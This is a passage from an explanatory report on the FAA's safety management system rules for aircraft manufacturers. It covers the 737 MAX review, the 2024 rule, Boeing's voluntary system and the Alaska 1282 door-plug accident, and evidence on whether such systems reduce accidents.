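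The FAA agreed with most of the inspector general's recommendations on United and said it would act on them by the end of 2026. More staff would help with the missed inspections. But the single inspector who found one problem at American did complete the inspection, so the FAA would also have to give inspectors the time and training to question an airline's decisions.

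## Why and how was the requirement extended to aircraft manufacturers in 2024?

At first, Part 5 covered only airlines. An airline can check its own pilots and mechanics, but it cannot easily find a flaw in the design of an aircraft it buys. In 2024 the FAA also required the companies that design and build aircraft, engines and propellers to run a safety management system (SMS). Congress had ordered the change after two crashes of a new Boeing airliner, but an industry committee had recommended it four years before the first crash.

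### The 737 MAX crashes and the 2019 review

The Boeing 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed shortly after takeoff from Jakarta. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa. Three days later, the FAA grounded the type in the United States. The two crashes killed 346 people (Shepardson and Freed, 2019, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*).

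The FAA was particularly concerned about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It asked an international team to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) presents the team's findings. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB, led its 28 members, who came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. None of the FAA members had worked on certifying the 737 MAX. The members did not have to agree on recommendations, so a recommendation may not represent the whole team's view.

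Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then modified it to act at low speed as well. In his covering letter, Hart wrote that MCAS had evolved from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". He asked whether poor communication was partly why nobody had dealt with the possible consequences. The team also found that the certification documents submitted to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function. According to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019), the team concluded that Boeing had withheld key information from pilots and regulators, and that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand the system.

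The FAA had certified the 737 MAX as a new version of an existing design, so Boeing had to reassess only the parts it changed and the parts those changes affected. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, but that the process did not adequately address how several changes might combine. Hart concluded more broadly that as aircraft become more complex, their systems can interact in ways that no regulation foresees, so an aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe.

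A strong argument for requiring an SMS is that the company must then look for hazards the regulations do not mention. According to the FAA, the review recommended that the agency encourage manufacturers to have a system safety function, such as an SMS, independent of their design organisation. Independence matters because engineers who have to finish a design on time may be reluctant to reopen it.

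### The 2014 recommendation

The FAA left manufacturers out of the SMS rule it proposed in 2010. In 2012 it formed a committee of companies and trade associations to study aircraft certification, including whether an SMS would help in design and manufacturing. The committee's final report, in October 2014, recommended requiring design and production organisations to have an SMS consistent with Part 5. By then, ICAO's standard for aircraft manufacturers had applied for almost a year.

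For the next several years the FAA relied on volunteers. By the end of October 2023, 30 design and production certificate holders had joined its voluntary programme, and the FAA had accepted the safety management systems of five. Manufacturers had also developed a common standard, a guide to implementing an SMS in design, manufacturing and maintenance firms. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *Certification Publications* lists its second issue, dated March 2022.

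The committee's report shows that the idea of a mandatory SMS predates the 737 MAX crashes and that parts of the industry supported it. But the FAA proposed the rule only after the crashes and an order from Congress, so these probably mattered more than the committee's advice.

### What Congress ordered

In December 2020, the U.S. Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020). Section 102 gave the FAA 30 days to start writing a rule that would require certain manufacturers to have an SMS consistent with ICAO's Annex 19. The requirement applied to manufacturers that hold both a type certificate and a production certificate, where the United States is responsible for both the design and the manufacture.

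Other sections of the Act changed how the FAA certifies aircraft, including how it authorises manufacturers' own staff to do some certification work, a practice called delegation. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) notes that Congress had itself encouraged the FAA to delegate.

According to the FAA, section 102 also required that employees be able to report problems confidentially and without fear of reprisal, and that manufacturers send the FAA summaries of those reports. It required each manufacturer to have a code of ethics that made safety its highest priority. The rule had to allow feedback from pilots and operators, to check that manufacturers' design assumptions still held in service.

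Such feedback is relevant to the 737 MAX. The 2019 review recommended that the FAA reconsider its standards for how quickly pilots recognise and respond to a failure, especially when several alarms sound at once. A manufacturer can use a simulator to test its assumption about reaction times, but reports from airline pilots may show that the assumption is wrong.

The FAA published its proposal on 11 January 2023 and received 186 submissions. It issued the final rule on 26 April 2024, and the rule took effect on 28 May.

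### Which companies the rule covers

The FAA estimated that about 65 design and production companies would need an SMS under the rule. The rule went further than Congress had required by including companies that share the work of designing and building an aircraft under a licence.

| Company | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Holds both the type certificate and the production certificate for the same product | Yes, as Congress required |
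| Builds a product under licence from the holder of its type certificate | Yes, by the FAA's choice |
| Holds a type certificate and licenses another company to build the product | Yes, by the FAA's choice |
| Foreign designer that holds only a validated type certificate and licenses production to another company | No |
| Holds a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing design | No |
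| Makes only parts or equipment | No |
| Repairs aircraft | No |

Suppose one company designs a small turboprop and licenses another to build it. Neither holds both the type certificate and the production certificate, so the Act would not have required either to have an SMS. The FAA used its general safety powers to extend the requirement to both kinds of company.

The FAA's proposal would also have applied to foreign designers that license others to build their aircraft. The Brazilian manufacturer Embraer pointed out that the United States would then be regulating design organisations that answer to another country's authority. The FAA said it had not intended this and changed the text. The rule still covers a foreign designer that obtains an American production certificate and builds the aircraft itself.

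The exclusion of parts makers and modifiers is harder to defend. Some commenters argued that companies making safety-critical components should have an SMS, and the Canadian and European regulators supported covering more of design and manufacturing. The FAA replied that it lacked enough information to justify wider coverage and that commenters had supplied no data on the benefits.

The FAA had considered an alternative based on the 2014 committee's advice, which would have covered most companies with a design or production approval. Makers of products not normally used for commercial flights would have been exempt. Other companies could have applied for an exemption if their part had little or no effect on safe flight. The FAA estimated that more than 3,000 additional companies would have needed an SMS and that over 3,000 others would have applied for an exemption. This would have added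 $32 million to the annual cost.

The rule therefore depends on which certificate a company holds, which does not always match the risk. A hot-air balloon manufacturer with both certificates needs an SMS, but a firm that makes only replacement parts for airliners does not. The alternative would have matched the risk more closely, but the FAA would have had to process thousands of exemption requests and oversee thousands of new systems.

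In their comments, the NTSB, EASA and Airbus wanted the FAA to require repair stations to have an SMS, while two trade associations called this redundant and expensive. The FAA left repair stations out of the rule and said it would keep collecting data. Companies outside the rule can still adopt an SMS voluntarily, and according to the FAA's *SMS for Design and Manufacturing Organizations* (2024), they receive a letter of acceptance if the agency accepts their system.

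### What a manufacturer has to do

A manufacturer's SMS has the same four components as an airline's, but the FAA added several steps. Suppose Calder now holds both certificates for its turboprop and was already building it when the rule took effect.

Calder must describe its organisation, summarising its aviation work, the purpose of its products, its operating environment, and the staff, equipment and facilities it needs. The FAA proposed this for airlines too, but dropped it because their operations specifications already contain the information. It kept the duty for manufacturers because a type certificate does not come with rules on how a company is organised. Without a description, some companies might have assumed that the SMS applied to their factories but not to their design offices.

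Calder had to submit an **implementation plan** for FAA approval by 28 November 2024. The plan must use this description to explain which existing or new procedures Calder will use to comply with Part 5. The FAA's estimates imply about 8 hours of paperwork for the description and 32 for the plan.

Calder must put the system into operation by 28 May 2027, the deadline in the 2024 rule. The FAA must approve the plan, but Part 5 has no separate step for approving the finished system. If the FAA asks, Calder must give it evidence of compliance. The FAA has issued an order to its staff on verifying and evaluating these systems.

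Calder must send the FAA a summary of its confidential employee reports every six months because it holds both certificates. Companies that hold only one do not have to do this.

A new manufacturer faces an easier entry test than a new airline. Larkfield Air, the invented airline, had to demonstrate its SMS before it could carry passengers. A company applying for a production certificate only has to submit an implementation plan, and then has 36 months to put its SMS into operation. It could therefore deliver aircraft for up to three years before its SMS had to be working, although it would still have to meet the FAA's other design and quality rules.

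The FAA gave an example of how the system should work on a production line. A technician unknowingly assembles aircraft with a badly calibrated tool. An airline's pilots later notice small, repeated problems with the flight controls, and the airline notifies the manufacturer. The manufacturer traces the fault to the tool, recalibrates it and adds inspections. It then identifies the other aircraft the tool may have affected and sends their operators maintenance instructions.

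### Could these duties have helped with MCAS?

The Modification and Replacement Parts Association complained that the new duties overlapped with existing certification rules. The FAA replied that Part 21 covers the product, while Part 5 covers how the company works. To certify an engine under Part 21, a manufacturer must show that dangerous failures are sufficiently unlikely. If the same manufacturer adopts a new process for designing engines, Part 5 requires it to consider whether that process could lead to an unsafe engine.

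On this reading, Part 5 might not have required Boeing to put MCAS itself through its SMS when engineers modified the software. It would have applied to Boeing's procedures for such changes, including how the people assessing safety learned of them. Hart raised a similar communication problem. Boeing's duty would have been clearer after the Lion Air crash, because a company must investigate accidents and assess any new hazard it identifies. Boeing would still have judged the risk itself, and the audits of American Airlines show that a company can rate risks too low.

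The rule also leaves out part of the 2019 review's advice. It requires an SMS rather than just encouraging one, but it does not require the safety function to be independent of the design organisation. Calder's accountable executive could designate the head of design as one of the managers who run the SMS. The FAA might object if the arrangement worked badly, but nothing in Part 5 prohibits it.

Feedback from airlines also has a gap. The FAA decided that its new requirement to notify other organisations of hazards would provide the feedback Congress wanted. But the requirement applies only to companies covered by Part 5, and Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines were not covered. An American manufacturer would have to investigate a warning from a foreign airline, but the airline's own country's rules would determine whether it had to send one.

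### Objections to the new paperwork

Congress required a code of ethics only for manufacturers, but the FAA extended it to every company under Part 5 because it did not want to imply that safety should be the highest priority for some companies and not for others. Piper Aircraft preferred to call safety a "core value". GAMA and the Aerospace Industries Association, which represents large manufacturers, feared that the "highest priority" wording could create a new legal standard of care. They suggested that a company's highest priority should be compliance with the applicable safety standards.

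That suggestion would have weakened the code considerably, because the 2019 review had warned that compliance was not always enough. The FAA kept its wording, saying that the code created no new standard of care and did not have to be a separate document, but that "safety must not be compromised" when it conflicts with other considerations.

Manufacturers have a duty to notify other organisations of hazards, but GAMA warned that export controls might make it illegal to share technical data with some suppliers abroad. The FAA did not mention export controls in its reply on trade secrets.

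Parts suppliers worried that manufacturers would use contracts to pass their new duties on to them. The Aviation Suppliers Association said a supplier with several customers might have to follow a different set of SMS requirements for each, at greater cost than running its own system. The FAA replied that manufacturers already impose quality requirements on their suppliers, and that parts makers could join its voluntary programme. This only partly answers the objection, because the rule does not require manufacturers to accept a supplier's voluntary SMS in place of their own requirements.

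The six-monthly summaries attracted the most direct criticism. Commenters feared that employees would report less if they thought the regulator might scrutinise them. The Modification and Replacement Parts Association pointed out that the FAA had no instructions to do anything with the summaries. The FAA replied that Congress had left it no choice. The statute that shields voluntary safety reports from public disclosure requests protects these summaries only when they come from manufacturers with both certificates, so the FAA did not require them from anyone else.

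GAMA and the Aerospace Industries Association also disagreed with the FAA about the cost, saying that preparing the summaries could cost almost $100,000 a year. The FAA allowed four hours for each summary because it expected companies to have already collected and analysed the reports for their own systems. At the hourly rate it used, that comes to about $740 a year for each manufacturer. Four hours seems low for a large manufacturer with thousands of reports, since someone must also remove details that could identify employees, but the industry's figure seems high if the company's database already sorts the reports.

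### The deadlines

According to the FAA, the Act gave manufacturers four years to adopt an SMS. The agency's own deadlines were later.

| Source | Deadline for a working SMS |
|---|---|
| The 2020 Act | 27 December 2024 |
| The FAA's 2023 proposal | 27 December 2025 |
| The FAA's 2024 rule | 28 May 2027 |

The final rule required manufacturers to submit only their implementation plans before the statutory deadline. The safety management system itself is due two years and five months after that deadline, more than eight years after the Ethiopian Airlines crash.

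The FAA extended its proposed deadline to three years after Pratt & Whitney, Piper, Gulfstream, the trade associations and others asked for more time. Their requests ranged from two to four years for the full system. The FAA noted that three years matched the time it had given airlines in 2015 and the advice of the 2014 committee. This is reasonable for a company starting from nothing, but generous for the large manufacturers that were already running a voluntary system.

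EASA had warned that a longer timetable might delay alignment with Annex 19 and with other regulators. Its own rules for design and production organisations began to apply on 7 March 2023 and had to be fully implemented by 7 March 2025. Europe had also required an SMS at maintenance organisations since December 2022. Some American manufacturers were subject to the European requirements, so they had a reason to finish earlier than the FAA required.

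### Costs and benefits

The FAA expected the whole rule to cost $47.4 million a year. Manufacturers accounted for only $4.9 million of that, including the FAA's administrative costs, or about $75,000 for each of the 65 companies. Most of the rest would fall on charter operators and air tour firms.

The figure is uncertain because the FAA calculated costs per employee at a small number of companies in its voluntary programme and applied the result to the rest of the industry. The FAA also assumed that manufacturers already running an SMS would have only minor extra costs, which probably helps to explain the low total. The estimate leaves out risk controls, which could include redesigning part of an aircraft and might cost far more than the SMS.

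The FAA did not put a monetary value on the benefits. It identified past accidents that an SMS might have helped to prevent, but could not say how likely an SMS would have been to prevent them. It still concluded that the benefits justified the costs.

This conclusion is plausible for manufacturers. At $4.9 million a year, the rule would cost $98 million over 20 years, excluding the cost of risk controls. If it prevented accidents that would have killed 346 people, as the two 737 MAX crashes did, the cost would be about $283,000 for each life saved. If it had only a one-in-ten chance of preventing them, the figure would be $2.8 million. The result depends mainly on that probability, which the FAA did not estimate.

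## What has Boeing's experience shown?

Boeing's record offers some evidence on whether a safety management system (SMS) can prevent accidents. The company was voluntarily running an SMS when it built a 737 MAX that later lost part of its fuselage in flight. Boeing had promised the system almost eight years before it built the plane, and the FAA had accepted it.

### How Boeing's staff certify aircraft for the FAA

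Congress first let aviation regulators delegate certification work in the 1920s, and a 2005 rule expanded the practice for organisations. In 2009, the FAA gave Boeing's airliner business authority to do this work on its behalf. By 2024, the Boeing unit responsible had more than 1,000 members. They inspect aircraft, approve designs and witness tests. They can also issue airworthiness certificates, the last step in production, when the FAA allows it.

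Boeing pays the people who perform delegated tasks for the FAA, but during those tasks they represent the FAA and are legally distinct from the company. FAA rules require Boeing to give them enough authority to do the work and to protect them from interference.

A member of the unit may find that a finished 737 does not match its approved design. If she refuses to sign, Boeing misses a delivery date. The managers who wanted the aircraft delivered may influence her pay, next assignment and chances of promotion. The unit's independence depends on whether she can refuse without losing any of these.

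The FAA would need far more staff if it stopped delegating. In 2023 it had 23 inspectors and 11 engineers managing Boeing's certificates, although others at the agency also work on new designs.

### Boeing's voluntary safety management system

In 2009, when the FAA asked whether it should require manufacturers to have an SMS, Boeing replied that it expected only small benefits to its own safety and compliance. It preferred that companies adopt such systems voluntarily, making regulation unnecessary, and wanted any rule to leave its existing safety processes alone.

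In December 2015, Boeing settled allegations from 13 FAA enforcement investigations, and the settlement required it to create an SMS. The FAA accepted the system in December 2020, after the two MAX crashes, and it began operating in June 2021. In the meantime, Boeing's board set up a permanent safety committee. The company also launched Speak Up, a confidential online reporting channel, and moved all its engineers under the chief engineer.

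The FAA accepted Boeing's safety management system for its airliner business as meeting the intent of Part 5 and ICAO's Annex 19. The FAA adviser assigned to the project told the NTSB that Boeing had established the necessary processes and procedures, and that the agency had watched the company use them. But by January 2024 Boeing had not fully extended the system to the 737 production line, which it was aiming to do in 2025. On EASA's four-grade scale, the system was present and suitable on paper, but operating only in some places.

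The FAA did little to check Boeing's safety management system after that. None of the inspectors the NTSB interviewed had audited the system or been trained to oversee one. An FAA manager said the agency had no guidance for overseeing a voluntary programme.

### What the expert panel found in February 2024

Section 103 of the 2020 Act required an expert panel to review manufacturers with delegated authority for large airliners. The panel began work in March 2023 and focused on Boeing. Its members included NASA specialists in safety culture and human factors, and the manager of the FAA office that oversees Boeing. They read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions, and interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* contains the panel's 27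 findings and 53 recommendations.

The panel found that Boeing's written procedures followed the ICAO and FAA frameworks, but that many employees could not show that they knew what the system was for. The documents were complex and kept changing, and Boeing described one revision of its main manual only as a "Major Rewrite". Boeing tracked how many employees completed the training but did not measure what they learned.

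Boeing had also kept its older safety processes running beside the new system, as it had wanted to in 2009. The panel thought this confused employees and threatened the new system's survival. Some employees doubted that the new system would last.

Boeing had detailed procedures for assessing product decisions, but none for working out which business decisions affected safety. A plan to raise production or replace retiring mechanics could therefore bypass the safety management system.

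The panel was particularly critical of the reporting channels. Employees were unsure which one to use, doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. Reports made to managers did not always reach the SMS, so Boeing could miss a pattern in them. A manager could also investigate a report from his own reporting line while deciding the pay and promotion of the person who made it. Some employees hesitated to report for fear of retaliation.

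The panel gave Boeing some credit for a reorganisation that had separated the delegated staff from the design engineers and business units, which reduced the opportunities for interference. But salary decisions and rankings for furlough (temporary lay-off) still left room for retaliation. Some delegated staff said that their managers had treated them differently, or made unrequested changes to their assignments, after they raised concerns. Some engineers still reported to their old supervisors.

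The FAA had weakened the unit too. FAA staff described cases in which the agency's managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit's members and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. A unit member who refuses to approve something is in a weak position if her employer can get FAA managers to overrule her.

These findings do not show how common the fear was. The panel relied mainly on qualitative analysis and described the results in words such as "many" and "some". Some interviewees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which could have made them more guarded.

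In a September 2024 statement, the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations in the *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*. Of these, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both.

### The missing bolts on Alaska Airlines Flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug tore off an Alaska Airlines 737-9 at about 14,800 feet. The plug filled an unused exit opening in the side of the aircraft, which was climbing away from Portland, Oregon, with 177 people on board. The pilots landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries.

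The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) concluded that Boeing delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have stopped the door plug from sliding upward. In September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug to reach rivets that needed repair. Boeing's instructions required a removal record, which would have led to an inspection after someone closed the plug. Nobody created the record, so nobody inspected the plug. It moved upward by fractions of an inch over the aircraft's 154 flights before the accident, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing led to Alaska Airlines door*.

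Boeing had known for a decade that its workers struggled with the removal instruction, which was more than 50 pages long and had more text on exceptions than on when to create a record.

| Sign of trouble with the removal instruction | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial revisions by Boeing | 2013–2023 | 11 |
| Violations Boeing disclosed to the FAA | 2018–2023 | 9 |
| Compliance actions by the FAA | 2018–2023 | 7 |
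| Alerts reminding or instructing staff | 2020–2023 | 12 |
| Speak Up reports from employees | January 2019–April 2024 | 35 |

Some of the Speak Up reports may date from after the accident, but the rest of the table shows that the information reached both Boeing and the FAA. Boeing responded with more revisions, reminders and training. The FAA accepted every corrective action, yet workers kept removing parts without the paperwork.

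Boeing's SMS did detect the problem. In June 2023, the company began a risk assessment of parts removal, partly because of these recurring faults. The assessment was still unfinished when the plug blew out seven months later. In the meantime, Boeing could have adopted a stopgap, as Larkfield did at Port Ellery. A second person could have checked for open or disturbed parts before an aircraft left each stage of the line. Part 5 would not have forced Boeing to add such a check by a particular date, because it sets no deadline for finishing a risk assessment.

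Boeing also missed the hazard of a less experienced workforce. Its output of 737s had fallen from about 52 a month before 2018 to fewer than 10 in the pandemic, and many experienced workers had left. In 2022 it began hiring quickly to raise production again, and many of the recruits had never worked in manufacturing. The head of the 737 programme estimated that 25 to 30 per cent of employees had more than ten years' experience after the accident, down from 50 per cent a decade earlier. The senior vice president of quality knew of no safety risk assessment of this change in the workforce.

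Boeing reviewed its readiness before raising production. According to the NTSB, it checked whether it had enough parts and workers to build the aircraft, but not what could go wrong if the workers were inexperienced, as it would have in a full safety assessment. On the day someone closed the Alaska aircraft's plug, no member of the team that normally worked on the doors was on shift.

The NTSB interviewed 15 managers, inspectors and production workers about safety culture, and none could explain what an SMS was. Most were comfortable raising concerns with their managers, although a few feared reprisals.

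### What the FAA missed at Renton

The NTSB named Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight as the probable cause of the accident, and the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing factor. Five FAA inspectors covered the 737 line. Between October 2022 and September 2023, the agency carried out 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged violations. None of these violations concerned the removal instruction, although the FAA had been dealing with Boeing about it since at least 2018.

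The FAA's planning software was partly to blame. It gave each factory a risk level from 1 to 5, but output, the number of models and reliance on suppliers alone put all of Boeing's main factories at the highest level every year. Inspectors knew that managers used this rating to plan audits, but not how it identified the areas to examine. FAA staff also normally destroyed violation records five years after closing a case, which made a ten-year pattern harder to see.

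CBS News reported that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the deficiencies should have been evident to both Boeing and the FAA. The Board recommended that the FAA keep older records, improve its systems for tracking repeated faults and convene an independent review of Boeing's safety culture. In a separate audit in October 2024, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found similar weaknesses in the FAA's planning and asked the agency to evaluate Boeing's SMS periodically. The FAA set target dates for its responses ranging from September 2025 to March 2028.

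### FAA action after the accident

The FAA grounded 171 aircraft for inspection the day after the accident. It also stopped Boeing from expanding 737 production beyond 38 aircraft a month. This kept Boeing near its existing output of 30 to 38 a month, well below the 52 it had once built. The limit stayed at 38 until October 2025, according to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026).

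The agency sent more inspectors to the factories, and its senior officials met Boeing weekly. It also required Boeing to produce a plan to improve quality and safety. Under the plan, Boeing tracks six measures, including hours of rework and jobs left unfinished when an aircraft leaves the factory, and a poor result triggers action through its SMS. Boeing also introduced a rule that a 737 may not move to the next position on the line with certain tasks unfinished unless managers justify the move in writing, with a risk assessment and a plan to control the risk. This rule connects the SMS to the production schedule, which the earlier system had largely failed to do.

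In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It had found hundreds of breaches of quality rules at Boeing's Renton factory and at the Wichita factory, then owned by Spirit AeroSystems, that made the 737's fuselages. Boeing had also sought airworthiness certificates for two aircraft that did not qualify.

The penalty also covered interference with the delegated staff. A member of the unit had decided that a 737 MAX did not meet the standards, and a Boeing employee outside the unit then pressed the member to approve it so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. This is the conflict the panel had worried about. The member rightly refused and the case came to light, but this one case does not show how many others gave in.

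Boeing paid the full $3.1 million fine in January 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026) reported that the public learned of the payment only in September, when the FAA confirmed it to Reuters. Ryan's *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (2026) also covered the eight-month delay. The FAA said it had imposed the maximum the law allowed. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had led a Senate investigation of Boeing, said the company could easily absorb such fines as a cost of doing business. The fine was indeed a small fraction of the price of one 737 MAX. The production limit probably gave Boeing a much stronger reason to improve, because it restricted how many aircraft the company could sell.

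### The return of certification authority

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production faults. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's wider delegated authority for three years. That September, the same month it proposed the penalties, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks.

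On 17 July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could issue all of these airworthiness certificates from 20 July. It cited "comparable production quality findings" over eight months in the weeks when Boeing issued the certificates and the weeks when the FAA did. The FAA said it would keep inspecting Boeing's production, SMS and safety culture, and that the change would let its inspectors spend more time earlier in the manufacturing process.

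Alternating weeks was a sensible test because both groups checked aircraft from the same factories over the same period. If Boeing's staff had found far fewer problems than the FAA's inspectors, that would have suggested they were more lenient. But the announcement didn't say how many problems each group found, and Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors. They may have faced less pressure to approve aircraft during the trial than they will in later years, when a delivery is late and nobody is comparing the results.

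The test also measured the final check, which inspectors could not have relied on to catch the missing bolts. Boeing had no authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2023, so the FAA must have issued the Alaska aircraft's. If two groups of inspectors find the same number of faults, both may be missing the same ones. The FAA's argument for moving its inspectors to earlier stages of production is therefore stronger than its evidence about the last stage.

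Some of the oversight reforms the FAA had promised the inspector general were not due until 2028. In November 2026 the inspector general announced another audit, which will examine how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*, an article on the German trade site airliners.de. The audit will cover the FAA's recently revised method for rating manufacturers' risks and its checks on the systems manufacturers use to monitor suppliers. It should help show whether the FAA has fixed the planning failures at Renton.

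### Was Boeing's system too new?

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's voluntary SMS was "an immature program that lacked formal FAA oversight" in the two years before Boeing built the Alaska aircraft. The Board expected that a fully developed system with FAA oversight would help Boeing find such risks in advance. In its press release, *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, the Board called the voluntary system "inadequate", which is a harsher judgement than "immature" because it implies that the system needed more than time to improve.

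The system's immaturity explains much of its failure. When workers opened the plug, the system had operated for only 27 months and had not fully reached the production line. The risk assessment of parts removal had begun three months earlier. Some workers had never heard of an SMS, so they could not use it to question a change in the workforce.

Boeing was partly responsible for how new its system was, however, since the FAA had required it in 2015 to create one. Large American airlines had to have their systems in place by 2018, but Boeing's was not working until 2021, and Boeing had still not finished extending it in 2024. A legal deadline might have made Boeing move faster.

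Making the SMS compulsory would not have been enough by itself. Boeing's quality system was already compulsory and had to include audits and corrective action, and the FAA had audited it in June 2023. It also failed to solve the removal problem for ten years. The SMS becomes a legal duty on 28 May 2027, and it could fail the same way if managers keep accepting reminders and extra training as solutions.

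### Could any system have withstood the pressure and weak oversight?

A more pessimistic explanation is that no SMS can do much when a company wants to build aircraft faster and its regulator overlooks the warnings. The evidence of poor oversight is strong. The FAA accepted corrective actions that did not work, planned its audits without using what it knew, and had not trained its inspectors to check an SMS. This helps to explain why Boeing's ineffective fixes lasted so long, but Boeing had already learned from its own audits and employees that workers were still breaking the procedure.

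The evidence on production pressure is mixed. The FAA found that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the delegated unit to approve an aircraft to meet the schedule, and Boeing had hired inexperienced workers to increase output. But most of the production workers the NTSB interviewed did not think the pressure was undue, and none reported being pushed to do work beyond their abilities. The NTSB attributed the missing bolts to confusing instructions and poor training.

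To get better evidence, the NTSB planned to survey Boeing's employees in October 2024, but a strike that began in September stopped most production for seven weeks. It abandoned the survey in December because the answers would no longer have reflected conditions in September 2023. It therefore could not assess Boeing's safety culture or say whether workers had faced harmful pressure.

Pressure to build more aircraft may also have had an indirect effect, by giving managers reasons to hire quickly, skip an assessment of the new workers' inexperience and leave a complicated instruction in place. Workers might then make more mistakes without feeling any pressure themselves. This is plausible, but the NTSB's evidence does not establish it.

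Weak oversight and an immature SMS probably made each other worse. Trained inspectors could have asked in 2023 why Boeing had not assessed the loss of experienced workers, and a mature SMS would have given them an assessment to examine. The changes at Boeing since 2024 cannot show which mattered more, because the FAA limited production and added inspectors while Boeing was revising its SMS. The FAA may learn more now that the production limit of 38 no longer applies and Boeing is certifying its own aircraft again.

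An SMS can limit production if managers enforce it. Boeing's rule against moving unfinished aircraft, for example, can slow the line. The pessimistic explanation therefore goes too far if it means that an SMS is useless under pressure. It is still unclear whether managers will enforce such rules when the FAA is paying less attention. The expert panel also doubted that the FAA could effectively oversee the wider SMS requirement, and recommended a plan to train the agency's engineers and inspectors.

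### What happened to the executives?

The FAA's $3.1 million penalty was against the company. Part 5 did not yet apply to Boeing when workers opened the door plug, so the company had no legal duty to name an accountable executive. Its senior leaders had jointly signed its safety policy. The NTSB found that senior leaders already knew about the problems with training and parts removal, but it did not assign legal blame to any of them because its job was to explain the accident.

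An accountable executive would have had a duty to review the removal problem and direct action to correct it. Investigators could then have asked that person why the risk assessment had taken seven months. Boeing, not the executive, would still have faced any penalty under Part 5.

Boeing's board separated the jobs of chairman and chief executive in 2019. In 2020 it allowed the company to recover incentive pay from executives who broke safety rules or negligently supervised someone who did, if the conduct could be expected to cause serious harm to Boeing, its customers or the public. Corry (2026), in *Boeing pays $3.1m FAA fine over safety violations*, reported that shareholders also sued Boeing executives, but a court dropped the case.

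Executives' bonuses gave them little reason to put safety ahead of production. The expert panel calculated that product safety made up about 4 per cent of the annual incentive award for 2022. The long-term incentive scheme also had a safety condition, which executives could meet by completing Boeing's SMS training.

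## Do mandated safety management systems reduce accidents?

Boeing is only one company, and its SMS was unfinished when the door plug came off, so its record is weak evidence about SMS in general. When the FAA extended the requirement in 2024, it based its case for SMS on reports of past accidents and acknowledged a lack of studies documenting lower accident rates under SMS. Researchers have found some evidence that such systems reduce injuries at work, but much less that they prevent rare disasters such as air crashes.

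### The FAA's count of avoidable accidents

The FAA looked at accidents from 2015 to 2019 among the operators it wanted to cover. It counted those that involved deaths or serious injuries and that an SMS could have made less likely or less harmful.

| Operators | Accidents | Deaths | Accidents an SMS could have mitigated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter and commuter (Part 135) | 215 | 121 | 35 | 16% |
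| Air tour | 33 | 16 | 4 | 12% |
| Both | 248 | 137 | 39 | 16% |

The 248 accidents include minor ones, but the 39 include only serious ones, so the share of serious accidents must be higher than 16 per cent. The FAA also said that an SMS might have helped avoid some of the minor accidents. It separately identified 11 accidents that an SMS at the aircraft's designer or manufacturer could have mitigated.

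The FAA chose which accidents to include by looking at each one's causes. It called the probability that an SMS would have succeeded "uncertain".

If an SMS had a 50 per cent chance of preventing each of the 39 accidents, the rule would have prevented about four a year, but at 10 per cent it would have prevented fewer than one. The accident reports cannot show which figure is closer, because they describe what went wrong at companies that mostly had no SMS.

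The FAA used the same kind of argument for the large airlines. In its 2015 rule, it identified 123 airline accidents in financial years 2001 to 2010 with causes that an SMS could have mitigated. It had initially counted 172, according to a footnote in the rule. The size of the change suggests the total depends heavily on how reviewers decide which causes an SMS could address.

The FAA's accident count supports the rule least for the smallest firms. The agency considered exempting charter and commuter operators that use only one captain, which would have removed 548 of the 1,848 companies. Only one of the 35 accidents involved such an operator. These firms probably fly much less than the others, so their accident rate may not be lower, but exempting them would have reduced the rule's estimated benefit only slightly. The FAA kept them in the rule, noting that some accidents in 2020 and 2021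 involved single-pilot operators.

### How the FAA reasoned about individual accidents

In its 2023 proposal, the FAA explained how an SMS might have changed the outcome of three accidents. Its argument is most convincing for the June 2015 crash of a single-engine aircraft, which killed the pilot and two passengers. The engine lost power because a coupling that drove the alternator failed. The engine maker's instructions did not warn that a badly tightened coupling could stop the engine.

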